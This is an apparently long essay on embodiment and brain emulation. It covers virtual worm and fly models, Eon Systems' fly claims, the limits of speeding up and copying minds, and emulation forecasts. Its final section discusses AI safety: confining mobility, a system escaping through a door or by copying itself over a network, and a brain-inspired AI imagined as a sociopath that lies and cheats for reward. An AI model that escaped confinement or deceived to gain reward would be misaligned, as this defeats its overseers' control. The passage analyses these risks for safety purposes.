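In papers of 1990 and 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, argued more broadly that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning should be fairly easy to add. He inferred this from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move and react to their surroundings, while human reasoning appeared only very recently. His robots had layers of control. The lowest steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Brooks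 held that "the world is its own best model", so none of the layers relied on a central map.

The approach worked well for insect-like skills. His six-legged robot Genghis could walk over rough ground, and iRobot, a company he co-founded, later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. In 1993 his group began building Cog, a humanoid upper body meant to learn from people somewhat as an infant does, but it never came close to a child's intelligence. That is discouraging for Bostrom's similar proposal, although Cog's computers were very weak by today's standards.

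The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a more philosophical argument in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would never find out what any of the symbols refers to, because every definition leads only to more symbols. From this difficulty, known as the symbol grounding problem, Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from an ability to recognise the things they refer to.

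Systems trained mainly on text and images are strong evidence against the boldest claim. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026, programmers were routinely giving such systems large pieces of work. Some of what Harnad thought required senses can also be learned from text. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern that partly matches how similar the colours look to people.

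A defender of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so a language model learns second-hand from their experience. A machine that learned like a child, from far fewer words, would have less of that experience to draw on. This is a fair point, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that an intelligent system needs a body of its own. Language models can also learn from the results of their actions without having limbs, for example by writing code, running it and reading the error message.

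Robots are still much worse than people at using their hands. They have trouble with soft or unfamiliar objects, with tasks that depend on touch, and with long chores in which one early mistake ruins the rest. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored about 26%, including credit for partly completed tasks. Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at perception and movement. One reason robots have such difficulty is that the internet contains trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Learning physical skills may therefore require physical experience, real or simulated, even if learning mathematics doesn't.

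### Keeping an emulation working

An emulation of an adult brain would already have benefited from a lifetime in a body. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could run for a short time without a new body, but that having a body and being able to communicate matter for longer runs, especially for a human mind. They cite a 1966 study as evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

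A very limited body might be enough, however. Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, leaves people able to move little except their eyes, yet many think clearly for years. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. These patients can still see, hear and usually feel, so their cases suggest a brain needs much less output than input.

If an emulation has to walk or use its hands, scanning only the brain creates another problem, because some motor learning happens in the spinal cord and would be lost. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic spinal cord and letting the brain adapt, but this might take months of the emulation's own time, during which its body would be more or less paralysed. At the speed of Lu and colleagues' simulation, three months of rehabilitation would take 16 to 30 years. Scanning the person's own spinal cord looks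 much easier, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons, or one for every 6,400 in the brain.

The brain also depends on the body's chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecules, including hormones and nutrients, and say that their levels mostly change no faster than about once a second. Tracking them would add little work to a program that updates its synapses 10,000 times a second. If the model also had to track how proteins interact, it would need to include about 650,000 kinds of interaction, most of them poorly measured.

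### Keeping the same person

Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides of the question of identity. One argument for copying the original body is that the brain and spinal cord tune a person's skills to their limb length, weight distribution and muscle strength. In support, they cite a 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, in which people reached for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. Their movements curved at first but straightened with practice. When the robot stopped pushing, the movements curved the opposite way because the participants' brains had learned to cancel the force and were still doing so. A pianist's emulation in a body with longer fingers might make mistakes for the same reason.

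But people in the experiment adjusted quickly, within a few hundred reaches. An emulation could do the same only if its synapses could change. Without long-term plasticity, it would keep the habits it learned in its old body.

The other argument is that hormones and the rest of the body's chemistry constantly influence mood and drives. If someone's temperament depends on their particular hormone levels, an emulation with generic levels might feel and act like a different person.

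The main reply is that people lose limbs, organs, sight and hearing without losing their memories or becoming someone else. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Andrew McKenzie, who distinguishes lasting identity, stored in the brain as memories and personality, from temporary states that the body influences. On this view, an emulation needs a body that responds sensibly to its commands and sends back usable signals, but it doesn't have to resemble the original body.

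This reply is convincing about arms and eyes but weaker for body chemistry. Someone who loses a leg keeps nearly all of their hormones, and nobody has lived with a wholly different chemical environment. But illness, pregnancy and ageing change hormone levels a great deal, and we don't usually conclude that the person has been replaced.

### Worms and flies in virtual bodies

Researchers can test some of these ideas by giving models of animal nervous systems a virtual body. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, built a simulated worm from the real worm's connectome and measurements of its body. Scientists had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project filled in other values from related channels in different species. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm could crawl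 but could not sense the effects of its movements.

In BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft body made of 3,341 small tetrahedra, and the body's movement through fluid changes what the worm senses next. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its wiring, cell shapes and 14 types of ion channel come from biological data. However, the researchers checked the model neurons against electrical recordings from only five cells, and they adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. When they removed the synapses and gap junctions, the worm no longer moved forward properly, so this movement depends on the network.

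Work on flies began with a virtual body, which Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built from microscope images of a fly. It has 67 segments and 102 ways for its joints to move, and it can fly through simulated air and stick to surfaces. The team used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to control the body by imitating recorded movements of real flies. The virtual fly walks, makes rapid turns in the air and steers through winding trenches, but its controller contains none of a fly's brain wiring.

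NeuroMechFly, from the Swiss university EPFL, is similar. Its designers based its 65 segments on X-ray scans, and its 2024 version can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. In one task, the team connected it to Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system. According to EPFL, this lets researchers estimate how real neurons might respond to what the virtual fly sees. Separate, engineered controllers still moved the legs.

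### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that seemed to be controlled by a simulated brain. Futurism reported that the company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, said the brain's own circuits were producing several distinct behaviours. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more cautiously, as a work in progress and a first step.

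Eon based the brain on a model by Shiu and colleagues and took the body, NeuroMechFly, from other researchers. The new part was the connection between them, which Eon had not released when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger's account of trying to replicate the demonstration, describes how this connection seems to work. The program appears to directly stimulate a type of neuron called P9, which makes flies walk forward, and to turn the resulting signal into an instruction to the virtual body. The blogger had hoped that the fly was instead walking towards food because it tasted sugar. NeuroMechFly's standard steering controller needs only two numbers, one for each side of the body, and software outside the brain model generates the rhythm of the legs.

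A real fly's brain sends its commands through about 1,300 descending neurons, according to EPFL's *Fruit fly brain shows how simple commands turn into complex behaviors*. Eon's model had no nerve cord to receive them, because FlyWire's map covers only the brain. The simulated brain may therefore influence when the fly walks and which way it turns, but engineers supplied the walking movements.

That makes Wissner-Gross's description misleading, though connecting a connectome-based brain to a body is still useful work. The company also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which looks unrealistic because researchers have mapped only about 0.2% of one at the level of synapses.

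### Game-playing flies and a walking machine

The male fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so in principle it can replace the hand-built link between brain and body. Mineault calls this a potential game changer for simulations. In a closed loop, what the fly senses affects its neurons, and those neurons choose its movement. Most of the game-playing flies he examined don't work this way, and the demonstrations relied mostly on heavy training or added programs. Mineault says getting the full loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

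*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which documents a personal hobby project, explains one reason a camera image can fade out before it reaches most of a simulated fly brain. In a real fly, the first few stages of vision use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and a model made only of spiking neurons can't pass these signals on. In the hobbyist's tests, the neurons that carry visual information to the central brain stayed at 0.9 Hz whatever the camera image. Two of the game demonstrations used constant background current or noise to compensate, but the responses were still weak or absent.

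The hobby project connects all 166,700 neurons of the male map to a small walking machine with mechanical legs. It uses the same simple neurons as Shiu and colleagues' model, and works in ticks of 20 milliseconds:

1. A webcam films the scene. Software splits the picture into a left and a right eye, and measures which way things are moving and whether anything is getting closer.
2. The software skips the stages of vision that don't work and adds current directly to the neurons that detect motion or approaching objects.
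3. The program advances the brain and nerve cord by 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds and counts each neuron's spikes.
4. The spikes reach 815 motor neurons, 384 of which would control a real fly's legs. The program pools the leg neurons into left and right groups and converts their activity into two motor speeds.
5. The machine walks. Its motion sensors and actual motor speeds feed back into the neurons for balance and leg position.

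Each tick takes about 14 milliseconds on a gaming graphics chip, so the simulation keeps up with real time. On an ordinary processor it takes 85 milliseconds, more than four times too slow. If the machine receives no command for 500 milliseconds, its motors stop.

Some signals travel through the wiring as a biologist would expect. Movement across the camera's view made a steering neuron on the left fire at 26 Hz and its partner on the right at 2 Hz. An approaching object drove the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump to 132 Hz.

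But the simulated brain has a serious fault. Almost any strong stimulus sets off about 410 neurons involved in smell and memory, which then fire at 400 Hz indefinitely because the model neurons don't tire. They keep the whole network firing at about 12 Hz. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fly's energy supply could support at most a third of that rate. The loop is also only partly closed. The machine's feedback reaches the senses of balance and leg position, but the webcam is attached to the computer, so walking doesn't change what the fly sees.

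The embodied models combine biology and engineering in different proportions:

| Model | From biology | From training, fitting or hand-built parts |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Wiring, cell shapes, ion channels, body | Properties of synapses |
| Vaxenburg and colleagues' fly | Body, movements to imitate | The whole controller |
| NeuroMechFly, 2024 version | Body, and wiring for vision in one task | Control of the legs |
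| Eon's fly | Brain wiring, body | Stimulation of walking neurons, link to the body, leg rhythm |
| Hobby walking machine | Wiring of brain and nerve cord | Early vision, conversion to two motor speeds, mechanical legs |

### Simulated and physical bodies

Simulating a body takes far less computing power than simulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a human skeleton with 200 rigid bones that ran on an ordinary workstation in 2004. They estimate that a body with about 600 soft, deforming muscles would need on the order of a hundred teraFLOP/s. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10 exaFLOP/s in the estimate for a human brain. Free software exists for much of this. OpenSim models muscles and bones in detail, while MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the virtual flies, is faster and handles contact with objects well.

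Researchers can slow a virtual body to match a slow brain model, restart it after a fall and run thousands of copies at once. This lets the model learn from far more practice than a physical body could provide before wearing out. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

Friction, soft materials and the feel of objects are hard to simulate, so skills learned in simulation may fail in reality. OpenAI reduced this problem by randomly varying the simulated physics, so that the controller couldn't rely on any one version. The physical robot hand still solved the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles in only about a fifth of its attempts.

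A physical body gets the physics right automatically, but it wears out, has to work in real time and can hurt people. It also needs an interface to convert the brain's motor signals into movements its joints can make. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the computer running the brain could be outside the body, as it is for the hobbyist's walking machine. The connection has to be fast and reliable, which is why that machine needs a rule for stopping when messages don't arrive.

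A virtual body may therefore be enough, at least at first, to develop intelligence or keep an emulation working. An emulation in a virtual room could still talk to people outside, read and do research. It would need a physical body only for physical work or to learn things about the world that the simulator gets wrong.

### The embodied Turing test

In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2023 Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which replaces conversation with animal behaviour. A virtual animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from the real animal's when it explores new places, reacts to threats or learns tasks. A virtual beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

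The test covers the abilities in which robots lag furthest behind, and an animal in an unfamiliar place can't succeed by repeating one memorised performance. But the test is still mostly a proposal, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has developed it into a full benchmark with agreed tasks and scoring.

The test also ignores what happens inside the model. Vaxenburg and colleagues' virtual fly might pass a version limited to walking and flying, even though its controller is nothing like a fly's brain. Passing would show that a model is a good simulation, but not that it is an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest combining tests of behaviour with predictions of neural activity and experiments that switch neurons on or off. If silencing the same neurons disrupted walking in the same way in a virtual fly and a real one, that would be much better evidence that the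 model works like a fly's brain.

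## From a brain-like system to a superintelligence, and when

A brain-like system with the abilities of one person would not yet be a superintelligence. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after, because people can run a program on faster hardware, copy it, move skills from one copy to another and change its structure, none of which they can do with a brain.

### Running faster

Bostrom's "weak superintelligence" has ordinary human abilities but works much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do nearly 17 minutes of human thinking every second and a year's worth in nine hours. Everything outside the computer would seem extremely slow to it.

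| Event | Actual time | Time it would seem to take |
|---|---|---|
| A person says a short sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| A robot arm reaches for a cup | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Bacteria grow overnight | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| Neurons mature in a dish | 1 to 3 months | 80 to 250 years |

Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or chemicals react any sooner. Movement has mechanical limits too. If an arm speeds up for the first half of a reach and slows down for the second, covering a distance d in time t takes an acceleration of

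a = 4d/t²

Moving a hand half a metre in half a second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and slowing down for the second, takes an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a little less than gravity. Moving it 1,000 times faster takes a million times the acceleration and a peak speed of 2 kilometres per second, which no robot arm could survive.

How much a project gains therefore depends on how much of it is thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of the time, and only the thinking gets 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by

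1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

A project that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments would finish only twice as fast. One that is 90% thinking would finish about 10 times as fast, and one that is 99% thinking, about 91 times. A mathematician could get almost the full benefit, but a biologist would get much less. A fast thinker could plan better experiments and so need fewer of them, or could simulate some, but a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it.

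A 1,000-fold speed-up may not be possible on ordinary computers. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, so it would have to run 65,000 to 119,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times the speed of a brain. Bostrom imagined processors doubling in speed every 18 months, which would make them about 1,000 times faster in 15 years. But clock speeds have hardly risen since the mid-2000s, and most of the progress since then has come from doing more calculations in parallel. That makes it easier to run many copies of a mind than one copy very fast, because a brain model has to finish each time step before it can start the next.

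An emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 microseconds to compute each step in real time, but only 0.1 microseconds at 1,000 times human speed. That is less time than a message usually takes to travel between chips across a data centre. If a five-compartment model of the human brain filled 20,000 H100 chips, each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need roughly 10 microseconds to update them, so the emulation could run at most about ten times faster than a person. Specialised hardware might do better, and so might a brain-inspired system that does less calculation. Language models already write much faster than people can type.

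### Speed is not the same as better thinking

In 1993 the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't. A fast human mind differs because ordinary human minds, given enough time, produced all existing science. One able physicist working uninterrupted for a thousand years might produce a great deal. But if a problem requires holding more ideas in mind at once than any person can, speed may not help.

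A sped-up person of average ability meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only if being "much smarter" than the best human brains includes getting answers quickly. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a mind that is also functionally better than a human one.

### Copying a mind

Copying a human emulation saves the time it takes to raise and educate a person. An emulation of 1 to 3 petabytes would take about 3 to 8 hours to copy over a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection, and the copy would know everything the original knew.

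Running the copies is expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that one human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics chips, even with simple neurons. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, which is 200 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. With the 100,000 chips it had in 2024, Colossus could run five such models.

Identical copies can save memory by sharing one set of synapse strengths. AI companies do something similar when they use one language model to answer many people at once. The saving shrinks as the copies learn different things, because each then needs to store its own changes.

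A thousand copies are also less useful than a thousand different experts, at least at first, because they have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. If the copies specialise and work together, they begin to resemble the scientific community. Bostrom doesn't count that community as a superintelligence, but the copies could still change the world as much as one would.

### Pooling skills

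Bostrom thought that if one AI excelled in a field, others could match it immediately by loading its program or its synapse strengths. This is true of artificial networks when the whole network is copied. He was less sure about combining the best parts of several AIs, which he said would depend on how the AIs were built.

Combining works best when the systems start out identical. Suppose two copies begin with the same synapse strengths, w₀, and one learns chemistry while the other learns law. A programmer could try to combine them by adding both sets of changes to the original:

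w = w₀ + Δ(chemistry) + Δ(law)

Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can give an artificial network several skills at once, usually with some loss of performance. It goes wrong when both kinds of learning change the same connections in conflicting ways.

The sum doesn't make sense for emulations of two different people, because no neuron in one brain corresponds exactly to a neuron in the other. A pianist's skill is spread over synapses that a lawyer's brain doesn't have. The lawyer's emulation would have to learn from the pianist's in the ordinary way, though perhaps faster. Designers of a brain-inspired system could avoid this problem by giving every copy the same layout from the start.

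### Editing the architecture

Changing the structure of a mind is the most direct way to improve its thinking, and also the least tested. Bostrom argues that it could be easy because humans split from other apes fairly recently, which left evolution too little time to add much new content to the human cortex. The improvement in human thinking may have come from changes to a few basic settings.

A large cortex alone isn't enough for human-like intelligence. Bostrom notes that whales and dolphins have larger cortexes than humans but don't have human language or abstract thought. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in theirs, well above the human number. He suggests that the missing ingredient could be as simple as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. That is possible, but nobody has identified such a drive, and an engineer can't work out what to change from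 a short evolutionary history.

An emulation would be hard to edit because its makers might not understand how it works. Even small chemical changes, such as a dose of a sedative, alter people's memory and mood, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger change. Researchers could try each edit on a copy and go back to the original if it failed. But some faults might not appear until the copy had run for months, and the failed copies might suffer.

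Brain-inspired systems are easier to edit because engineers chose their structure. Developers routinely enlarge or rearrange networks and measure the results. If AI systems can do part of this work, each generation helps build the next. This is Bostrom's main reason for expecting superintelligence soon after human-level AI. The speed of this process depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for large training runs and new chips.

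### Grading the old forecasts

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were very good. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and he assumed this speed would double every 12 to 18 months. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, which is one doubling every 15 months. He also allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines this powerful. They needed only about two, since Microsoft had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics chips by 2020.

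| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2004 to 2008 | 1998 | Right (2005) |
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁷ in 2015 to 2024 | 1998 | Right (2018) |
| Neuroscientists know the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012 | 1998 | Wrong |
| $1 million buys enough computing power for a spiking network the size of a human brain by 2019 | 2008 | Wrong, by a factor of about 100 |
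| $1 million buys enough for detailed electrophysiology by 2033 | 2008 | Very unlikely |
| Superintelligence by 2033 has a probability below 50% | 2008 | Still open |

The guess about neuroscience was the weak one, since specialists still disagree about how the cortex learns.

The dates of 2019 and 2033 come from the faster trend in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. They concern only the price of hardware, not when anyone would have an emulation. In 2020, $1 million bought about 100 V100 chips with a combined speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, while the roadmap required 10¹⁸ for spiking networks. To reach the 10²² needed for electrophysiology by 2033, computing power per dollar would have to double every eight months from 2020.

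In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He explained that the original paper had outlined a case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, without denying that someone could also make a case against it. A single outcome can't show whether his probability was right, but it was sensible for 2008, when, as he noted, there had been no major breakthrough in general AI.

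### Sandberg's model of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced single dates with a range. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result comes up. In this one, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If hardware is ready in 2050, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2065, for example, emulation arrives in 2065. Sandberg made the following assumptions:

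- The necessary level of detail is uncertain by about one level either way, centred on detailed electrophysiology.
- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every tenfold range in between equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows past trends but eventually levels off.
- Serious work on scanning whole brains starts at some point in the next 30 years, and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
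- The time needed to turn a scan into a working model is much less certain, with a spread of 30 years.

Sandberg's model was run 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. The middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing costs, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common last requirement, and computers never became good enough in 51% of runs.

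He describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, so the exact years deserve little weight. The order in which the requirements arrive matters more because it affects how suddenly a superintelligence could follow. If hardware comes last, people will have years of warning from animal emulations, and the first human emulation may need a computer costing up to a billion dollars. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be powerful enough to run enormous numbers of emulations, or a few very fast ones, as soon as someone finds the missing knowledge.

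The second case looks more likely now than it did in 2014, because a lack of data seems a bigger barrier than hardware. But memory is expensive enough that the first emulations would probably still be few and slow.

### Current estimates for a fly, a mouse and a human

Schons offers the most detailed recent forecasts, and gives wide margins of error with them.

| Target | Source | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
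| Fly or zebrafish larva | Schons | 3 to 8 years | About $100 million |
| Fly and zebrafish larva | Allen Institute | 3 to 8 years | – |
| Mouse | Eon Systems | Within two years of March 2026 | – |
| Mouse | Schons | 2030s, or ten years later | $1 billion, or ten times as much |
| Human | Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, or ten times as much |
| Human | Allen Institute | Likely "a few decades away" | "Unprecedented" |

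The Allen Institute's article of May 2026 describes the report that Schons led. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote that report, so the article isn't independent support for Schons's dates.

The $100 million budget for emulating a fly brain is closer to a minimum, because it omits the cost of some experiments. In his guide of October 2025, Schons allots $25 million to recordings, $50 million to wiring maps of the same animals, and $10 million to a virtual body and experiments on neuromodulation, plus a reserve. He gives no figure for additional experiments on plasticity and neuromodulation because he can't estimate their cost, though his definition of a faithful emulation includes both.

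Estimates of the cost of mapping the mouse brain's wiring have fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading to cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job to take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automatic proofreading, though his guide puts a first map at $200 million to $300 million. An emulation would also need data on what the neurons do. He expects recordings of a whole mouse brain to take another 20 to 50 years, so a mouse emulation in the 2030s would depend on inferring function from structure, which is unproven.

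The cost estimate for a human brain is even less certain. Schons extrapolates from the mouse and estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. That is more than the tens of billions he gives for a complete emulation, so the lower figure makes sense only if costs keep falling. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human brain without any one person's memories.

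Eon's mouse target, which The Decoder reported, is much harder to defend. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* called the company's schedule "ambitious", "to put it mildly". In M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, Wissner-Gross said the company was still collecting the wiring and activity data it would need to attempt a mouse brain simulation. By comparison, Google Research and its partners have a $33 million project to map 2% to 3% of a mouse brain in five years.

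Eon Systems' fly doesn't make the schedule more believable. The company itself says the fly largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the claims of an "uploaded" fly by calling for agreed standards of success. *The digital sphinx* tests whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body. A reviewer says the paper's combined brain and body model convincingly imitated an animal's behaviour after reinforcement learning. If training can produce convincing behaviour with the wrong animal's brain, a video of a realistic fly is weak evidence of an emulation.

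### Will other AI come first?

Human emulation would probably arrive after human-level AI of another kind. Schons's optimistic date for human emulation is the late 2040s, and his cautious one runs from the late 2060s to the end of the century. AI researchers' forecasts for other kinds of AI are mostly earlier. A survey that Bostrom cited around 2014 gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

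Those surveys may already be too cautious. By 2026, AI systems could do many programming and research tasks that take a skilled person hours, and AI companies were using them to help develop their successors. No brain emulation could do any intellectual work. Forecasts of AI have often been wrong, and progress could stall before machines match people at everything, but AI is now far ahead of brain emulation.

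Better AI would help with some stages of emulation more than others. It could trace neurons, correct maps and fit models to data. Schons doubts this would greatly shorten the whole project, because the main delays come from handling tissue, and chemistry and physics determine how long that takes. Preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and cultured neurons need months to mature. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would also test everything on mice first. Even if human-level AI appeared tomorrow and money were unlimited, a human emulation would probably take at least another year.

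Emulation could still come first if governments stopped other AI research for decades but allowed work on brains to continue, or if AI progress stalled and emulation, which only a few hundred researchers work on now, received far more money. Otherwise, the first emulated human would probably enter a world where other AI systems already did most intellectual work at a much lower price. People might still want emulations for medicine, brain research or preserving a person, but they would no longer need them to reach superintelligence.

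### Partial success and the spillover argument

Writing in The Conversation after his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom predicted that work towards emulating the human brain would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

Researchers will understand parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it. They will first get an accurate model of one type of neuron, then perhaps a learning rule, then the workings of a small circuit. AI developers could use any of these without waiting for the rest, and may need only a few to build a capable machine, while a faithful human emulation needs nearly every part to be right. AI developers also have far more money and engineers than brain emulation researchers do.

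Some people who worry about AI conclude that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. They hope a finished emulation would be safer because it might have human motives, whereas a machine built with a few parts copied from the brain might be powerful without having them. Bostrom worried that builders who copy from the brain can succeed without understanding what they have made, which he compared to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers.

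One proposed way to avoid this problem is to copy the brain without understanding it, by scanning it and running the result. But researchers need to test models of neurons and small circuits along the way, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of it. Another proposal is to leave out long-term plasticity, so that the project never has to discover the brain's learning rules. That would reveal less, but the emulation might stop behaving like a person within minutes. Filling gaps in the data by training the model to perform well makes the problem worse, because training can produce any mechanism that works, whether or not the human brain uses it.

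Some brain research might make AI safer. Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring is worthwhile partly because it could show how human social instincts work, which designers of a brain-like AI would want to know. Schons began his work hoping that emulation could reduce the dangers of AI, but says he is now less certain because AI is developing so quickly.

Bostrom's prediction about the order is convincing, because useful fragments of knowledge are much easier to obtain than a complete brain. The claim of serious harm is weaker, because it requires neuroscience to speed up AI noticeably, and most recent progress in AI has come from larger networks, more data and better engineering. A field of a few hundred researchers is unlikely to change the date of superintelligence by much while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on other methods. The danger would be greater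 if those methods stopped improving, because the companies would then have more reason to look for the brain's learning rules.

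## What physical mobility adds to the danger

A builder can choose from several degrees of mobility, from a computer with no moving parts to the thinking machine Turing imagined roaming the countryside. Who could get hurt depends on how mobile the machine is.

| Degree of mobility | What the system can do | Who it could hurt directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | See and hear | Nobody |
| Simulated body | Move and act inside a program | Nobody outside the program |
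| Arm on a fixed base | Grip, lift and push things nearby | Anyone within reach |
| Mobile robot in a closed area | Go anywhere inside a fence or locked room | Anyone who goes in |
| Unconstrained mobility | Move and act among people, with no enforced limit on area, speed or force | Anyone it can get to |

An enforced limit, such as a locked door or a motor too weak to break a bone, still holds when the system's software goes wrong. An order to stay in the kitchen is not an enforced limit, because it works only if the software works.

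Even a slow machine can reach a lot of people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries lunches at 4 miles an hour. In ten minutes it could be anywhere within about 1.07 kilometres if nothing gets in its way. That is an area of 3.6 square kilometres, compared with about 3 square metres for a fixed arm with a reach of one metre.

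A robot with no internet connection could still escape by walking out of an open door. A system with only a camera and an internet connection might copy itself to another computer, and physical barriers would not stop it. Builders need separate precautions against these two kinds of escape, although a system that got onto a network might also take control of somebody else's robot.

### The argument for limiting mobility

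The case for keeping a brain-like system confined has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system may have aims, or make mistakes, that harm people.
2. A mobile body lets it cause that harm directly, without anyone acting on its behalf.
3. Movement makes it harder to supervise and to stop.
4. Builders should therefore limit its mobility until they have shown that it is safe.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions: that the harm prevented outweighs the learning and work lost, and that builders can show that a system is safe.

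Every complex machine makes mistakes, and that alone makes the first premise true. It is less clear whether a brain-like system would also have harmful aims, because imitating the brain might give it human motives.

### Would an emulation keep human values?

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI, because they would have our values. An emulation of a kind person would presumably not want to push anyone down the stairs. But people with human values also start fights and wars, a drawback Salamon illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

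Even a good person's emulation might not stay good. Its operators could save it while it felt cooperative and restart it from that point whenever it began to object. They could also edit it, and Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Anyone who stole a copy could do the same. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

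An emulation would also be new to its situation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* suggests that mishandling or emotional distress could harm it, and distressed people don't always behave as they normally would. If its robot body had motors stronger than the original person's muscles, and its software didn't correct for that, a friendly handshake could crush someone's fingers.

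All of this assumes that the emulation is faithful. If its builders filled gaps in their data by training the model to perform well, they would have less reason to expect it to have human motives. It might resemble the original for half a minute and then diverge as it learned in ways that no human brain does, so a short conversation wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Motives in a brain-inspired system

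A brain-inspired system need not share any human motives. In Byrnes's design, the system's motives depend largely on the rewards that programmers put in its steering subsystem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence but not which rewards would make a system care about people. He assumes the result would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats to get its reward.

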